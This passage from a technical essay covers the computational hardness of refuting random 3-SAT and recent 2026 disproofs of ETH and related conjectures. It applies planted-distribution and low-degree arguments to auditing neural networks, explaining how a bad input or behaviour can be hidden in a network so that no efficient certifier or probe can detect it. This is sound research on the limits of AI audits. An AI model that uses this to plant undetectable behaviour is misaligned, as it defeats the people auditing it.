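Barak, however, asks how hard anyone had tried to refute random formulas. Physicists and the organizers of solver competitions had studied random 3-SAT intensively, but mostly at densities where solutions exist. Survey propagation, a method from physics that works very well on satisfiable random 3-SAT, does not seem to apply above the satisfiability threshold.

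The hypothesis also lacks the support that NP-completeness gives to worst-case conjectures. A reduction shows that one problem is at least as hard as another by translating instances of the second into instances of the first. Almost all known reductions build their output from small, carefully designed pieces, so the formulas they produce do not look random. Barak considers a proof of Feige's hypothesis out of reach even assuming that P ≠ NP or that factoring integers is hard.

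A reader's comment under *Truth vs Proof*, the blog version of the essay, explains why theorists still want random instances. Suppose someone designs an instance that defeats SoS and proves that its value is low. That proof is a short certificate that a different algorithm might find. The counting argument for random formulas provides no such certificate.

Barak judged the evidence inconclusive but thought it pointed towards the hypothesis being true. He also thought it was too early to protect state secrets with encryption based on the hypothesis.

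### An algorithm that beats exponential time

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved in October 2026, was a stronger claim about worst cases. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed it in 1999, and far more researchers relied on it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the first proof on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which presents a proof by an internal research version of Claude, followed a day later. For every fixed k, the algorithms count the solutions of a k-SAT formula in time

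2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

apart from a polynomial factor. If the density is bounded, the log log n disappears. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis falls too, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, because it implies ETH. Both companies' results have proofs in Lean. In the case of OpenAI, the version checked by Lean has a slightly weaker bound that is still subexponential.

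Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's algorithms with a small example. The formula (a or b) and (b or c) has five solutions. One can count them by scoring each clause 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, multiplying the two scores, and adding the products over all eight assignments. The clauses share b, so one cannot count each clause separately.

Replacing b in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)·b + T·c changes the total to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only c, so the formula splits into a part on a and b with three solutions and a part on c with one, giving 3 × 1 = 3. Since the line has slope −2, its value at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5, the true count.

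For a large formula, the total is a polynomial in T of high degree. The algorithm computes its values and derivatives at points where the formula almost splits into small groups of variables. A few summaries, such as the number of true variables in a group, account for the remaining connections between groups. Larger groups, more summaries and more derivatives all increase the running time, and balancing them brings the exponent below any fixed fraction of n.

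Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of tables and simplifies it in levels. According to Majdoddin, each level squares the number of tables but reduces the exponent in the amount of computation only by a constant factor. With a factor of 1/√2 per level, reducing the exponent from 1 to the roughly 1/10,000 needed for general 3-SAT takes 27 levels. Squaring a number 27 times raises it to the power of about 134 million, which helps explain why the algorithm has an advantage only on enormous inputs.

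The table shows where the proved bounds start to beat older methods. The first three rows depend on the constant hidden in the O of OpenAI's general bound, and Dias and Lima tried several values for it. They also traced the actual constants for random 3-SAT near the satisfiability threshold and found a value of about 600,000.

| Bound | Older method | Size at which the bound is better |
|---|---|---|
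| OpenAI, hidden constant 2 | trying every assignment | 10^32 variables |
| OpenAI, hidden constant 3 | trying every assignment | 10^126 variables |
| OpenAI, hidden constant 10 | trying every assignment | 10^3517 variables |
| OpenAI, random 3-SAT at density 4.26 | trying every assignment | 2^(5.3 × 10^11) variables |
| Anthropic, density 1, original | best known algorithms | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic, density 1, with Majdoddin's changes | best known algorithms | 2^420 clauses |
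| Anthropic, general 3-SAT, original | best known algorithms | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables |

Szeider shows in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper tries every assignment on inputs with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The algorithm in the appendix, which achieves the stated bound, also tries every assignment on inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, or 2^266.

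Better constants alone will not close this gap. Majdoddin proves that a broad class of algorithms, including Anthropic's, gives no improvement on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Dias and Lima show that the method with the blended variables takes at least 2^(Ω(√n)) time on random 3-SAT above density 3, although this limit does not apply to OpenAI's sharper versions. Both results again apply only to particular methods.

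### What this changes for refutation

The papers on ETH do not discuss refuting random formulas, so the consequences in this subsection are inferences.

At constant density, the new algorithms refute random 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n/√(log n))), even though every resolution refutation of such formulas has size 2^(Ω(n)) and SoS needs degree proportional to n. Those lower bounds are still true, but they do not apply to all algorithms, even on the same distribution. Gaussian elimination was already an example of this for parity equations, but those have an algebraic structure that 3-SAT lacks.

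Strong refutation can also be done in subexponential time. Majdoddin observes that Anthropic's method can compute, for every j, how many assignments satisfy exactly j clauses, in time 2^(O(m/√(log m))). The largest j with a nonzero count is the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied at once. At constant density, m is proportional to n, so the method certifies the best possible bound in time 2^(o(n)).

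Any version of Feige's hypothesis that requires time 2^(δn) for a fixed δ > 0 is therefore false. Both forms of his own polynomial-time version are unaffected, because time 2^(n/√(log n)) is still far from polynomial. Barak's suggested limit of 2^(n^(1−o(1))) is also consistent with the new algorithms. But part of his evidence was the belief that the worst-case problems resist every 2^o(n) algorithm. That belief was wrong, and only the weaker version, with n^(1−c) in place of o(n), remains possible.

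The change affects only a narrow range of densities. Once the density exceeds some power of log n, refutation with the Kikuchi matrices is again faster than with the new algorithms.

Worst-case theory has adjusted to the loss of ETH in a similar way. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can decide the satisfiability of every CNF formula of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0. The new running times do not contradict it. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, the hypothesis rules out finding the smallest vertex cover in a graph with n vertices in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), where ETH ruled out 2^o(n).

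### How other hardness conjectures fared

ETH was not the only casualty of 2025 and 2026.

| Conjecture | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 3-SAT needs time 2^(δn) for some δ > 0 | false |
| 3SUM hypothesis | finding three of n numbers that add up to zero needs time about n² | false, exponent at most 1.9992 |
| Shortest-paths hypothesis | finding shortest paths between all pairs of n points needs time about n³ | false, exponent at most 2.9995 |
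| Quasi-polynomial low-degree conjecture | failure of low-degree polynomials rules out faster noise-tolerant algorithms | false |
| Quantum analogue of Feige's hypothesis | random quantum 3-SAT is hard to refute at large constant density | false |
| Unique Games Conjecture | a certain approximation problem is NP-hard | proved |
| Feige's hypothesis | random 3-SAT is hard to refute at large constant density | open |

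Alman and Vassilevska Williams disproved the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses in October 2026, building on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) contains notes from about two years earlier on why people believed the hypotheses, mainly because many had looked for faster algorithms and failed. The notes' writer also regretted the lack of an equivalent of the Cook–Levin theorem, which shows that a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to each hypothesis. Feige's hypothesis also rests on failed searches for algorithms and lacks a theorem like Cook–Levin.

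The Unique Games Conjecture, by contrast, has been proved. It concerns systems of equations on pairs of variables, where each value of one variable determines the value of the other. The conjecture states that distinguishing systems in which almost all the equations can be satisfied together from those in which almost none can is NP-hard. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof by an internal OpenAI model, formalized in Lean, that gives a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to this problem. In a 2012 essay, Barak had guessed that the conjecture was false and that SoS would solve the problem in reasonable time, partly because nobody had found instances on which SoS failed. The proof implies that, if P ≠ NP, such instances exist for every constant degree of SoS. Barak also leaned towards Feige's hypothesis in that essay, and the two guesses together show that experts can misjudge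 hardness in either direction.

The low-degree conjecture applies more directly to random instances. The low-degree method tests whether any polynomial of degree D in the input has a clearly different average under a null distribution than under a planted one, relative to its typical size under the null. The conjecture is that if no such polynomial exists and the distributions are sufficiently symmetric, no algorithm that tolerates a little noise can distinguish them in time of about n^D. Theorists have used this prediction for many problems where they have no other evidence of hardness.

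Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari disproved this form in 2025, in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. They hid an error-correcting code in the planted distribution. Polynomials of degree up to nearly n cannot distinguish this distribution from random data, but a noise-tolerant decoding algorithm finds the code in quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(O(log n)). Since this is slower than any polynomial, the counterexample does not refute a version of the conjecture that only rules out polynomial-time algorithms. Random 3-SAT contains no known code of this kind, but a low-degree bound cannot by itself show that a problem has no hidden structure to exploit.

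### How much weight the hypothesis can bear

The failures in the table differ in size. ETH and the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses specified exact exponents, so a tiny improvement was enough to disprove them. Disproving Feige's hypothesis would require cutting the running time at constant density from 2^(n/√(log n)) to polynomial. The versions for higher densities are easier to disprove. A polynomial-time refuter for random 3-SAT with n^1.49 clauses would disprove the common version but not Feige's. An argument about audits should therefore assume no more than it needs, and preferably nothing about exact exponents.

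Larger surprises are possible. Chan and Xu found a polynomial-time algorithm for random quantum 3-SAT, although their method does not work for ordinary 3-SAT.

It is hard to say how much recent AI systems have tested the hypothesis. None of the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science in the *OpenAI Math Collection* is about refuting random formulas. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it received, so the lack of a result is weak evidence for the hypothesis even if somebody did pose the question. Feige's polynomial-time hypothesis still looks more likely true than false, mainly because every known method fails at constant density and disproving it would take a large improvement. But the events of 2026 are a reason for less confidence than the decades of failed attempts once seemed to justify.

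Barak's essay proposes a more direct test, in which someone publishes random 3-XOR systems with a hidden assignment that satisfies nearly all the equations and invites others to find it, similar to the RSA challenges to factor large numbers. Anyone could check a proposed answer by substituting it into the equations. Finding hidden assignments is not known to be equivalent to refutation, but the effort spent on such challenges would at least be visible.

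## Showing that a certificate is out of reach: hidden solutions and a worked network

Theorists usually show that a certificate is out of reach by hiding the property. They describe one way to generate ordinary objects that lack the property and another way to generate objects that have it but look ordinary. If no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds apart, none can certify that the ordinary ones lack the property. The same argument applies to formulas, graphs, matrices and networks.

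### A certifier is also a detector

Suppose a null distribution generates networks that almost never show behaviour B, and a planted distribution generates networks that each show it on at least one input. A certifier, like a refutation algorithm, may give up but never wrongly declares B absent. It declares B absent for a fraction δ of the null networks.

Now give the certifier a network without revealing which distribution it came from.

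- If the network is null, the certifier accepts with probability δ.
- If the network is planted, B is present, so the certifier never accepts.

We can therefore distinguish the two distributions by guessing "null" whenever the certifier accepts. This test has advantage δ, the difference between the two acceptance probabilities, and takes no longer than the certifier. So if every efficient algorithm has an advantage of at most ε, no efficient certifier accepts more than a fraction ε of the null networks. If a planted network lacks B with small probability η, the limit becomes ε + η.

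Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, gives this argument for cliques in random graphs and points out that the theorist may choose any planted distribution that has the property. The argument depends on soundness, so it does not apply to a method that may err on rare networks.

Random 3-SAT shows how much the choice of planted distribution matters. The obvious way to plant a solution is to pick a secret assignment and keep only random clauses that it satisfies. Each literal is true in four of the seven satisfying patterns, so it agrees with the secret assignment with probability 4/7. Counting signs therefore reveals the planting, because at density 50 a variable occurs about 150 times, and about 86 of those occurrences have the sign that matches the secret assignment, compared with 75 by chance.

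Using only patterns with an odd number of true literals removes this bias, but Gaussian elimination then finds the solution. Replacing 1 per cent of the clauses with random ones makes Gaussian elimination fail, but the secret assignment no longer satisfies every clause. The planting therefore supports only the claim that strong refutation is hard.

### The low-degree method

A proof that two distributions look alike to every polynomial-time algorithm would generally settle P versus NP, so theorists rely on weaker evidence. The most common kind comes from the low-degree method, whose measure of success for polynomials f in the input is

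Adv(D) = max over f of degree at most D of E_planted[f] / √(E_null[f²]),

where E denotes an average. If Adv(D) stays bounded as the instances grow, no polynomial of degree D separates the distributions strongly, meaning with a gap between its two averages much larger than its usual fluctuations. If Adv(D) tends to 1, no such polynomial separates them even weakly.

The maximum is easy to compute when the null inputs are independent fair coins with values +1 and −1. Every polynomial is then a sum of products of distinct variables, each with a coefficient. Under the null distribution, the average of f² is the sum of the squared coefficients, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

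Adv(D)² = sum of (E_planted[product])² over all products of at most D variables.

The empty product contributes 1.

For example, take a random graph on n vertices in which each pair is joined with probability 1/2. Write +1 for an edge and −1 for a missing one. To plant a colouring with q colours, give each vertex a random colour and delete the edges between vertices of the same colour. Two vertices share a colour with probability 1/q, so the average of each variable is −1/q, and

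Adv(1)² = 1 + n(n − 1)/(2q²).

With a million vertices and 20,000 colours, this is about 1,251. The polynomial that achieves it is essentially the number of edges. The planted graph has about 12.5 million fewer edges than an unplanted one, a gap of 35 standard deviations, so counting edges is enough to detect the planting.

### Easy detection, hard certification

Counting edges does not certify that a graph has no such colouring. A random graph of this size almost certainly has none, because 20,000 colours would require at least 50 vertices with no edges among them, and the expected number of such groups is about 10^−133. But a certifier has to reject every graph that has such a colouring, including those with a normal number of edges, and the edge count detects only one way of hiding a colouring.

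Kothari, Vempala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Planted Coloring Easier than Planted Clique?*, construct plantings that are harder to detect. Their first improvement adds edges between differently coloured vertices until the total matches that of a random graph with no planted colouring. The single-edge terms in the formula then vanish, but the product of the three variables in a triangle still averages about −1/q². Each of the roughly n³/6 triangles contributes the square of that average, for a total of about n³/(6q⁴), which is large when q is well below n^(3/4).

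The second improvement gives each vertex two random labels, a and b, each from 1 to q. Two vertices with the same a are never joined. Two vertices with the same b but different a are always joined, and all other pairs are joined with probability 1/2. The a-labels are a valid colouring, and the nearly complete groups formed by the b-labels cancel the contribution from triangles.

| How the colouring is hidden | What reveals it | Works when q is well below |
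|---|---|---|
| Deleting edges within each colour | number of edges | n |
| Also adding edges between colours | products over triangles | n^(3/4) |
| Two labels per vertex | products over cycles of length 4 | n^(2/3) |

When q is well above n^(2/3), no polynomial of degree up to nearly (log n)² detects the last planting even weakly, so by the reduction none refutes colourability either. An eigenvalue method refutes colourability when q is below about √n/2. The range between √n and n^(2/3) remained open, though Kothari, Vempala and colleagues conjecture that refutation is hard there too.

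Easy detection of one planted distribution therefore does not imply easy certification, but in the low-degree setting, easy detection of every planted distribution does. A polynomial refutes a property if it is at least 1 on every graph with the property and its mean square on random graphs is close to 0. Kothari, Vempala and colleagues prove that if no polynomial of degree D refutes the property, there is a planted distribution that no polynomial of degree D can detect. Their proof applies von Neumann's min-max theorem to a game in which one player picks a polynomial and the other picks a graph. It does not show how to construct the planted distribution.

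Sparse graphs have a similar gap. In graphs where every vertex has d neighbours, a planted colouring with k colours, for a large constant k, becomes easy to detect once d exceeds k², according to Wein, while refuting k-colourability becomes easy only once d exceeds 4k². For 100 colours, the two thresholds are 10,000 and 40,000 neighbours.

### What low-degree evidence is worth

The usual benchmark for polynomial time is a degree of about log n, because polynomials of this degree can simulate eigenvalue methods. Suppose the eigenvalues of an n by n matrix lie between −1 and 1 under the null distribution, and planting adds one at 1.1. For even p, the trace of the matrix's p-th power, which is the sum of the eigenvalues' p-th powers, is at most n under the null distribution and at least 1.1^p under the planted one. For n = 1,000,000, p = 146 is enough to tell the two distributions apart. If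 the matrix entries are polynomials of constant degree in the data, the test has degree of order log n.

A low-degree polynomial can imitate an eigenvalue computation only when there is a clear gap between eigenvalues, and each case needs its own approximation. Schmidhuber and Hastings note that the eigenvalue certificate for k-XOR is not itself a low-degree polynomial. A lower bound on polynomial refuters therefore does not automatically show that their certificate is the best possible.

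The main argument for the method is that in dozens of problems on graphs, matrices and tensors, listed by Wein, low-degree polynomials begin to fail at about the same point as the best known polynomial-time algorithms. The general conjecture that all algorithms with a comparable running time fail where low-degree polynomials do is false, even for polynomial time. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) gives an algebraic counterexample that withstands noise.

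Adv(D) compares averages, so a bounded value does not rule out that some other feature of a low-degree polynomial differs between the distributions. In *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) prove that for bit strings in which order carries no information, if Adv(D) is small enough, no algorithm, however slow, can detect the planting after a little noise is added. For Gaussian matrices they prove only that triangle-type statistics fail for patterns of constant size. Ruling out eigenvalue methods would require the same result for patterns of about log n edges.

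Researchers continue to use the method. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) treats the failure of low-degree polynomials as convincing evidence that a natural problem is hard, and as stronger evidence when tests that compare a polynomial with a cut-off also fail. *Improved Certificates for Independence Number in Semirandom Hypergraphs* (2026) uses a planting that low-degree polynomials cannot detect to argue that refutation is hard in hypergraphs, where an edge can join more than two vertices.

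### A network with squared activations

The best worked example for an auditor is a problem from physics that can be read as a small neural network. Let W be a symmetric n by n matrix whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/n, or 2/n on the diagonal. For large n, its eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2. The network takes n inputs, each +1 or −1, and outputs f(x) = xᵀWx. In terms of the eigenvalues λ_i and unit eigenvectors v_i of W, this is

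f(x) = λ_1(v_1·x)² + … + λ_n(v_n·x)².

Hidden unit i computes v_i·x and squares it, and the output layer adds the results with weights λ_i. The auditor wants to prove that no input pushes the output above some limit.

The output on a fixed input is Gaussian over the choice of W, with mean 0 and variance 2n, so it exceeds cn with probability at most exp(−c²n/4). There are 2^n inputs, so the expected number whose output exceeds cn is at most exp(n(ln 2 − c²/4)), which tends to 0 as n grows if c is above 2√(ln 2), or about 1.67. The Parisi formula from statistical physics gives the true maximum, about 1.526n. As with random formulas, these calculations describe the process that generates W and do not certify anything about a given W.

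An eigenvalue bound does give a certificate. Every input has squared length n, so the output is at most n times the largest eigenvalue, or about 2n. The bound is loose because the top eigenvector is not close to a vector of +1s and −1s. Replacing its entries with their signs gives an input whose output is only about 1.273n.

| Quantity | Output |
|---|---|
| Typical size for a random input | √(2n) |
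| Input made from the signs of the top eigenvector | 1.273n |
| Best input that a fast algorithm finds | close to 1.526n |
| True maximum | 1.526n |
| Eigenvalue certificate | 2n |

The third row comes from an algorithm that Andrea Montanari published in 2018. If a widely believed conjecture from physics holds, an attacker can use it to find nearly the worst input efficiently. In *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (2019), Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein argue that no polynomial-time certifier improves on 2n by any fixed fraction of n. If they are right, the claim "no input pushes the output above 1.6n" is true for almost every large W, but no efficient certifier can prove it for most of them.

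### Hiding a bad input in the network

An input whose output is near 2n would have to lie almost entirely in the span of W's top eigenvectors, those with the largest eigenvalues. Adding a large enough multiple of xxᵀ to W would plant such an input x, but it would also raise the largest eigenvalue above 2 and make the planting detectable. Bandeira and colleagues instead keep the eigenvalues of W and rotate its eigenvectors so that the span of the top ones nearly contains a random vector of +1s and −1s.

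To show that this planting is hard to detect, they relate it to a problem about Gaussian samples. The samples are N vectors in n dimensions. Under the null distribution, all their entries are independent with variance 1. Under the planted distribution, the variance along a hidden direction is only 1 + β, where β is between −1 and 0. The hidden direction is a random vector of +1s and −1s scaled to length 1. When β is close to −1, it is almost perpendicular to every sample.

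A certifier for the network would give us a detector that solves this problem. For the limit of 1.6n, we can take N = 0.98n samples and a variance of one millionth along the hidden direction.

1. Find the space perpendicular to all the samples, which has dimension 0.02n.
2. Draw a fresh Gaussian matrix and keep only its eigenvalues.
3. Build W by assigning the largest 2 per cent of the eigenvalues to random perpendicular directions in that space, and the others to random perpendicular directions in the span of the samples.
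4. Run the certifier on W. Guess "null" if it certifies the limit of 1.6n, and "planted" otherwise.

If the samples are null, they span a random subspace, so W has exactly the distribution of an ordinary Gaussian matrix. The certifier then succeeds with high probability. If the samples are planted, at least 99 per cent of the hidden vector's squared length lies in the space from step 1. The eigenvalues there are all above about 1.79, and the others are at least about −2. Scaled back to entries of +1 and −1, the hidden vector gives an output of at least

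(0.99 × 1.79 − 0.01 × 2) × n, or about 1.75n.

A sound certifier cannot certify 1.6n for this W, so the detector answers correctly in both cases.

The low-degree method predicts that no efficient detector exists. With r = β²N/n, the squared advantage for a fixed degree D tends to the terms up to r^(D/2) of the series

1 + r/2 + 3r²/8 + 5r³/16 + …

For r below 1, the full series sums to 1/√(1 − r). In the example r is about 0.98, so the squared advantage is at most about 7 in the limit. Bandeira and colleagues prove that it stays bounded even when the degree grows almost as fast as n/log n. By the usual correspondence between degree and running time, detection then takes nearly exponential time. Once r exceeds 1, the series diverges, and the smallest eigenvalue of the samples' covariance matrix reveals the hidden direction.

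A squared advantage of 7 is bounded but well above 1, so the calculation does not rule out detectors that are only somewhat better than guessing. The conclusion therefore covers certifiers that accept almost every random W, but leaves open whether a certifier could accept, say, a tenth of them. Bandeira and colleagues expect the result to hold for any fixed fraction of accepted matrices, because a certifier's bound should hardly vary from one large random matrix to another.

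The small remaining variance along the hidden direction is essential. If it were zero, the hidden vector would lie exactly in the space from step 1, and LLL, an algorithm that finds short vectors in lattices, could recover it. Wein describes this case, where low-degree polynomials fail but LLL succeeds, as a warning about problems without noise. LLL works only when there is very little noise, and a fixed variance of one millionth is already too much when n is large. The evidence still suggests that certifying the network is hard, because a certifier must also be correct on the noisy planting.

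### Sum-of-squares bounds for the same network

Every convex relaxation that runs in polynomial time yields a certificate, so if Bandeira and colleagues are right, none can certify a bound much below 2n. Two papers support this for sum of squares, with proofs that don't rely on the low-degree conjecture. *A Tight Degree 4 Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (2019) proves that degree 4 does no better than the largest eigenvalue for large n. (Physicists call this quadratic function the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian, up to sign and scale.) *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick via Planted Affine Planes* (2020) extends the lower bounds to higher degrees.

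Planted distributions also help to prove such bounds. A technique called pseudo-calibration fills in the table of fake averages by matching the planted distribution on low-degree polynomials. The fake average of the constant 1 must then be close to 1, and checking this is essentially the same calculation as bounding Adv(D). Checking that no square has a negative average is much harder. *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (2023) shows for several problems that the table passes the second check when it passes the first, but whether this holds in general is an open question.

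An SoS lower bound shows that one family of certifiers fails. A low-degree bound instead shows that one family of detectors fails, and it applies to certifiers through the reduction. The two kinds of evidence agree for this network.

### Certifying that a matrix preserves lengths

A second example is a single linear layer, given by a matrix A with M rows and N columns, where M < N. The matrix has the restricted isometry property if it roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector, meaning that for every v with at most s nonzero entries, the squared length of Av is within a factor of 1 ± δ of that of v. Engineers use such matrices in compressed sensing to reconstruct a sparse signal from few measurements, and the property guarantees that the reconstruction works. A certificate would prove that the layer doesn't stretch or shrink any sparse input beyond these bounds.

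Random Gaussian matrices almost always have the property as long as s is at most of order δ²M/log N, but deciding whether a given matrix has it is NP-hard in the worst case. *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) therefore studies certifiers that never accept a matrix without the property and accept at least two thirds of random matrices. The reduction involves the same kind of certifier, here with an acceptance rate of 2/3.

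The known certifiers work only up to a much lower sparsity than the one up to which random matrices have the property. *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that certification is hard once s is well above √M. It also improves on the 2016 result, which applied only when δ shrinks to zero as the matrix grows. Ignoring constants, random matrices with a million rows and two million columns have the property at δ = 1/2 up to a sparsity of about 17,000, but certification is expected to become hard above about 1,000.

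### What the argument needs in an audit

Cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient algorithm can detect some kinds of behaviour deliberately hidden in networks. An auditor needs three things to turn a claim like this into a limit on certificates.

- A stated null distribution, which describes how clean networks arise. For the quadratic network, this is the Gaussian distribution of W. For a trained network, it would have to cover the architecture, the data and the randomness in training.
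- A planted distribution close to the null one. Its networks must violate the exact claim under audit, and efficient algorithms must be unable to tell them from clean networks.
- The same information for detector and certifier. If the certifier also reads training logs, the planted networks must come with logs that look equally genuine.

The low-degree calculation also requires the averages of many polynomials under the planted distribution. These averages have an exact formula for the Gaussian network but usually not for trained networks, so an auditor who can state both distributions may still be unable to do the calculation.

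## Certifying that no simple rule fits the data: the equivalence of learning and refutation

The certificates discussed so far concern a network's inputs. An auditor may also want one about its internal activations, the numbers that its hidden units compute on the way to an output. Suppose a company says that nobody can read applicants' ethnicity from the activations of its hiring model. The usual test is to train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the concept from the activations. If the probe does no better than guessing, the auditor has learned something about one probe, and another might succeed. The claim to be certified covers a whole class C of classifiers, such as all linear ones:

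> Every classifier in C mislabels at least a fraction η of the examples.

Each example is a vector of activations, labelled by whether the concept is present. Certifying that no classifier in C fits the data is again a refutation problem, with the classifier's weights as the assignment and each labelled example as a constraint. Weak refutation proves that no classifier in C fits every example, and strong refutation proves that every classifier in C fails on at least a fixed fraction of them.

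If the labels are coin flips, a counting argument shows that the claim that no simple rule fits the data is almost always true. Linear classifiers can label a million examples with 1,000 activations each in at most about 10^3435 ways, wherever the points lie. Any fixed labelling agrees with 57 per cent or more of the coin flips with probability below 10^−4256. So, almost certainly, every linear classifier mislabels more than 43 per cent of the examples. As with random formulas, the calculation does not certify this for a particular data set.

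### From a learner to a refuter

Leslie Valiant introduced the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model in 1984, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys it. In this model, a learner receives random examples that some unknown classifier in C labels correctly. With high probability, it must return a hypothesis with small error on new examples from the same distribution. In agnostic learning, the labels need not match any classifier in C, and the hypothesis must have error at most opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error of any classifier in C. A proper learner returns a member of C, while an improper one may return any function that is quick to evaluate.

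Improper learners are hard to rule out, because they may find a good hypothesis outside C even when nothing in C fits. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, got around this with labels so random that no efficient learner can fit them with any function. Their reduction turns a PAC learner for C into a refuter:

1. Run the learner on examples drawn at random from the given sample.
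2. Measure the error of its hypothesis on the whole sample.
3. If the error is above 1/4, declare that no classifier in C fits the sample. Otherwise, give up.

If some classifier in C does fit the sample, the learner's guarantee makes a false declaration unlikely, and repeated runs make it rarer still.

If the labels are coin flips, the learner's hypothesis still depends only on the examples it reads and its own random bits. Suppose it reads 1,000 examples of 101 bits each, including the label, and uses no random bits. It can then return at most 2^101,000 different hypotheses. The probability that a fixed function errs on at most a quarter of m random labels is at most 2^(−m/8). With m = 808,800, the probability that any of the possible hypotheses errs on that few is at most 2^−100, so the refuter almost always succeeds.

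This refuter is slightly weaker than those in earlier sections. It works on every sample, but it can err with a small probability over its own random choices, and it produces no proof that others can check.

### Turning clauses into labelled examples

A learner for C can therefore exist only if refuting random labels for C is feasible. To link this to random formulas, we have to turn clauses into examples. Simply labeling every clause "true" fails, because a classifier that always outputs "true" would fit the examples perfectly.

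Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, solved this by mixing in clauses of their own. Vadhan (2017), in *On Learning versus Refutation*, gives a simpler version. For 3-SAT and 1,000 examples, it makes each example by flipping a coin:

- **Heads:** take the next 67 clauses of the formula as a group and label the group "true".
- **Tails:** draw 67 fresh random clauses and label the group "false".

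If the formula is random, both kinds of group look the same and the labels are pure noise. If an assignment satisfies the formula, it satisfies all the clauses in every "heads" group, but it satisfies all the clauses in a given "tails" group with a probability of only (7/8)^67, or about 1 in 7,700. The rule that labels a group "heads" when the assignment satisfies all its clauses then fits all 1,000 labels with a probability of at least 87 per cent.

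The opposite rule, "is this group false?", is a small formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), meaning an OR of ANDs of literals. A group is false if any of its clauses is false, and a clause is false if all three of its literals are false. The encoding gives each position in the group one bit for every literal that might stand there. "The literal in this position is false" is then an AND of bits, which is true when the position holds none of the literals that the assignment makes true. The whole rule is a DNF with 67 terms, so a good enough learner for small DNFs would refute random formulas.

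The 2013 paper relied on the assumption about general random CSPs that Allen and colleagues later disproved. The reduction was unaffected, and Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz replaced the assumption with one about k-SAT. The new assumption is that for every d there is a k such that no polynomial-time algorithm refutes random k-SAT with n^d clauses. This goes beyond Feige's hypothesis but is consistent with the spectral threshold of n^(k/2).

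Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn DNFs on n variables if the number of terms may grow faster than log n. No efficient learner can achieve even an error of 1/2 − 1/n^c, for any constant c, because boosting, which combines many weak hypotheses into an accurate one, would turn such a learner into an accurate one. The same holds for ANDs of more than log n linear classifiers.

The evidence supports only lower bounds well below the running time of the best known algorithm, roughly exp(n^(1/3)). Vadhan points out that each group needs about 2^k clauses, so even the strongest plausible k-SAT assumption gives only a quasi-polynomial lower bound when the learner may use any number of examples.

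### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier, or halfspace, labels a point by which side of a hyperplane it lies on. If some halfspace fits every example, linear programming finds it. If none does, it finds weights under which the average of the positive examples equals the average of the negative ones. These weights are a certificate that anyone can check, because a separating hyperplane would put the two averages on different sides. But the certificate shows only that each halfspace gets at least one example wrong, much as Gaussian elimination shows only that at least one equation fails.

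Learning halfspaces may become hard once a few errors are allowed. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, assumes that strongly refuting random K-XOR is hard with n^(c√K·log K) equations, for some constant c > 0 and every K. For large K, this is far fewer than the n^(K/2) equations that known algorithms need. Under this assumption, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing, even if it knows that some halfspace errs on at most 0.1 per cent of examples, or any other fixed positive fraction, and every input coordinate is +1 or −1.

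Under a stronger assumption, in which K grows as a power of log n, no efficient algorithm can distinguish samples on which every halfspace misclassifies almost half the examples from samples on which some halfspace misclassifies only a vanishing fraction.

### From a refuter back to a learner

Vadhan proved the converse for PAC learning, so a class is efficiently learnable exactly when random labels for it are efficiently refutable. In this version of refutation, the points are arbitrary and only the labels are random, as in the semirandom formulas discussed earlier.

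Suppose a refuter takes samples of 1,000 examples. It outputs "unfittable" with probability at least 2/3 when the labels are random, and at most 1/3 when they come from a classifier in C. If we replace the random labels with the classifier's labels one at a time, the probability of that output falls by at least 1/3 over the 1,000 steps, an average of at least 1/3,000 per step.

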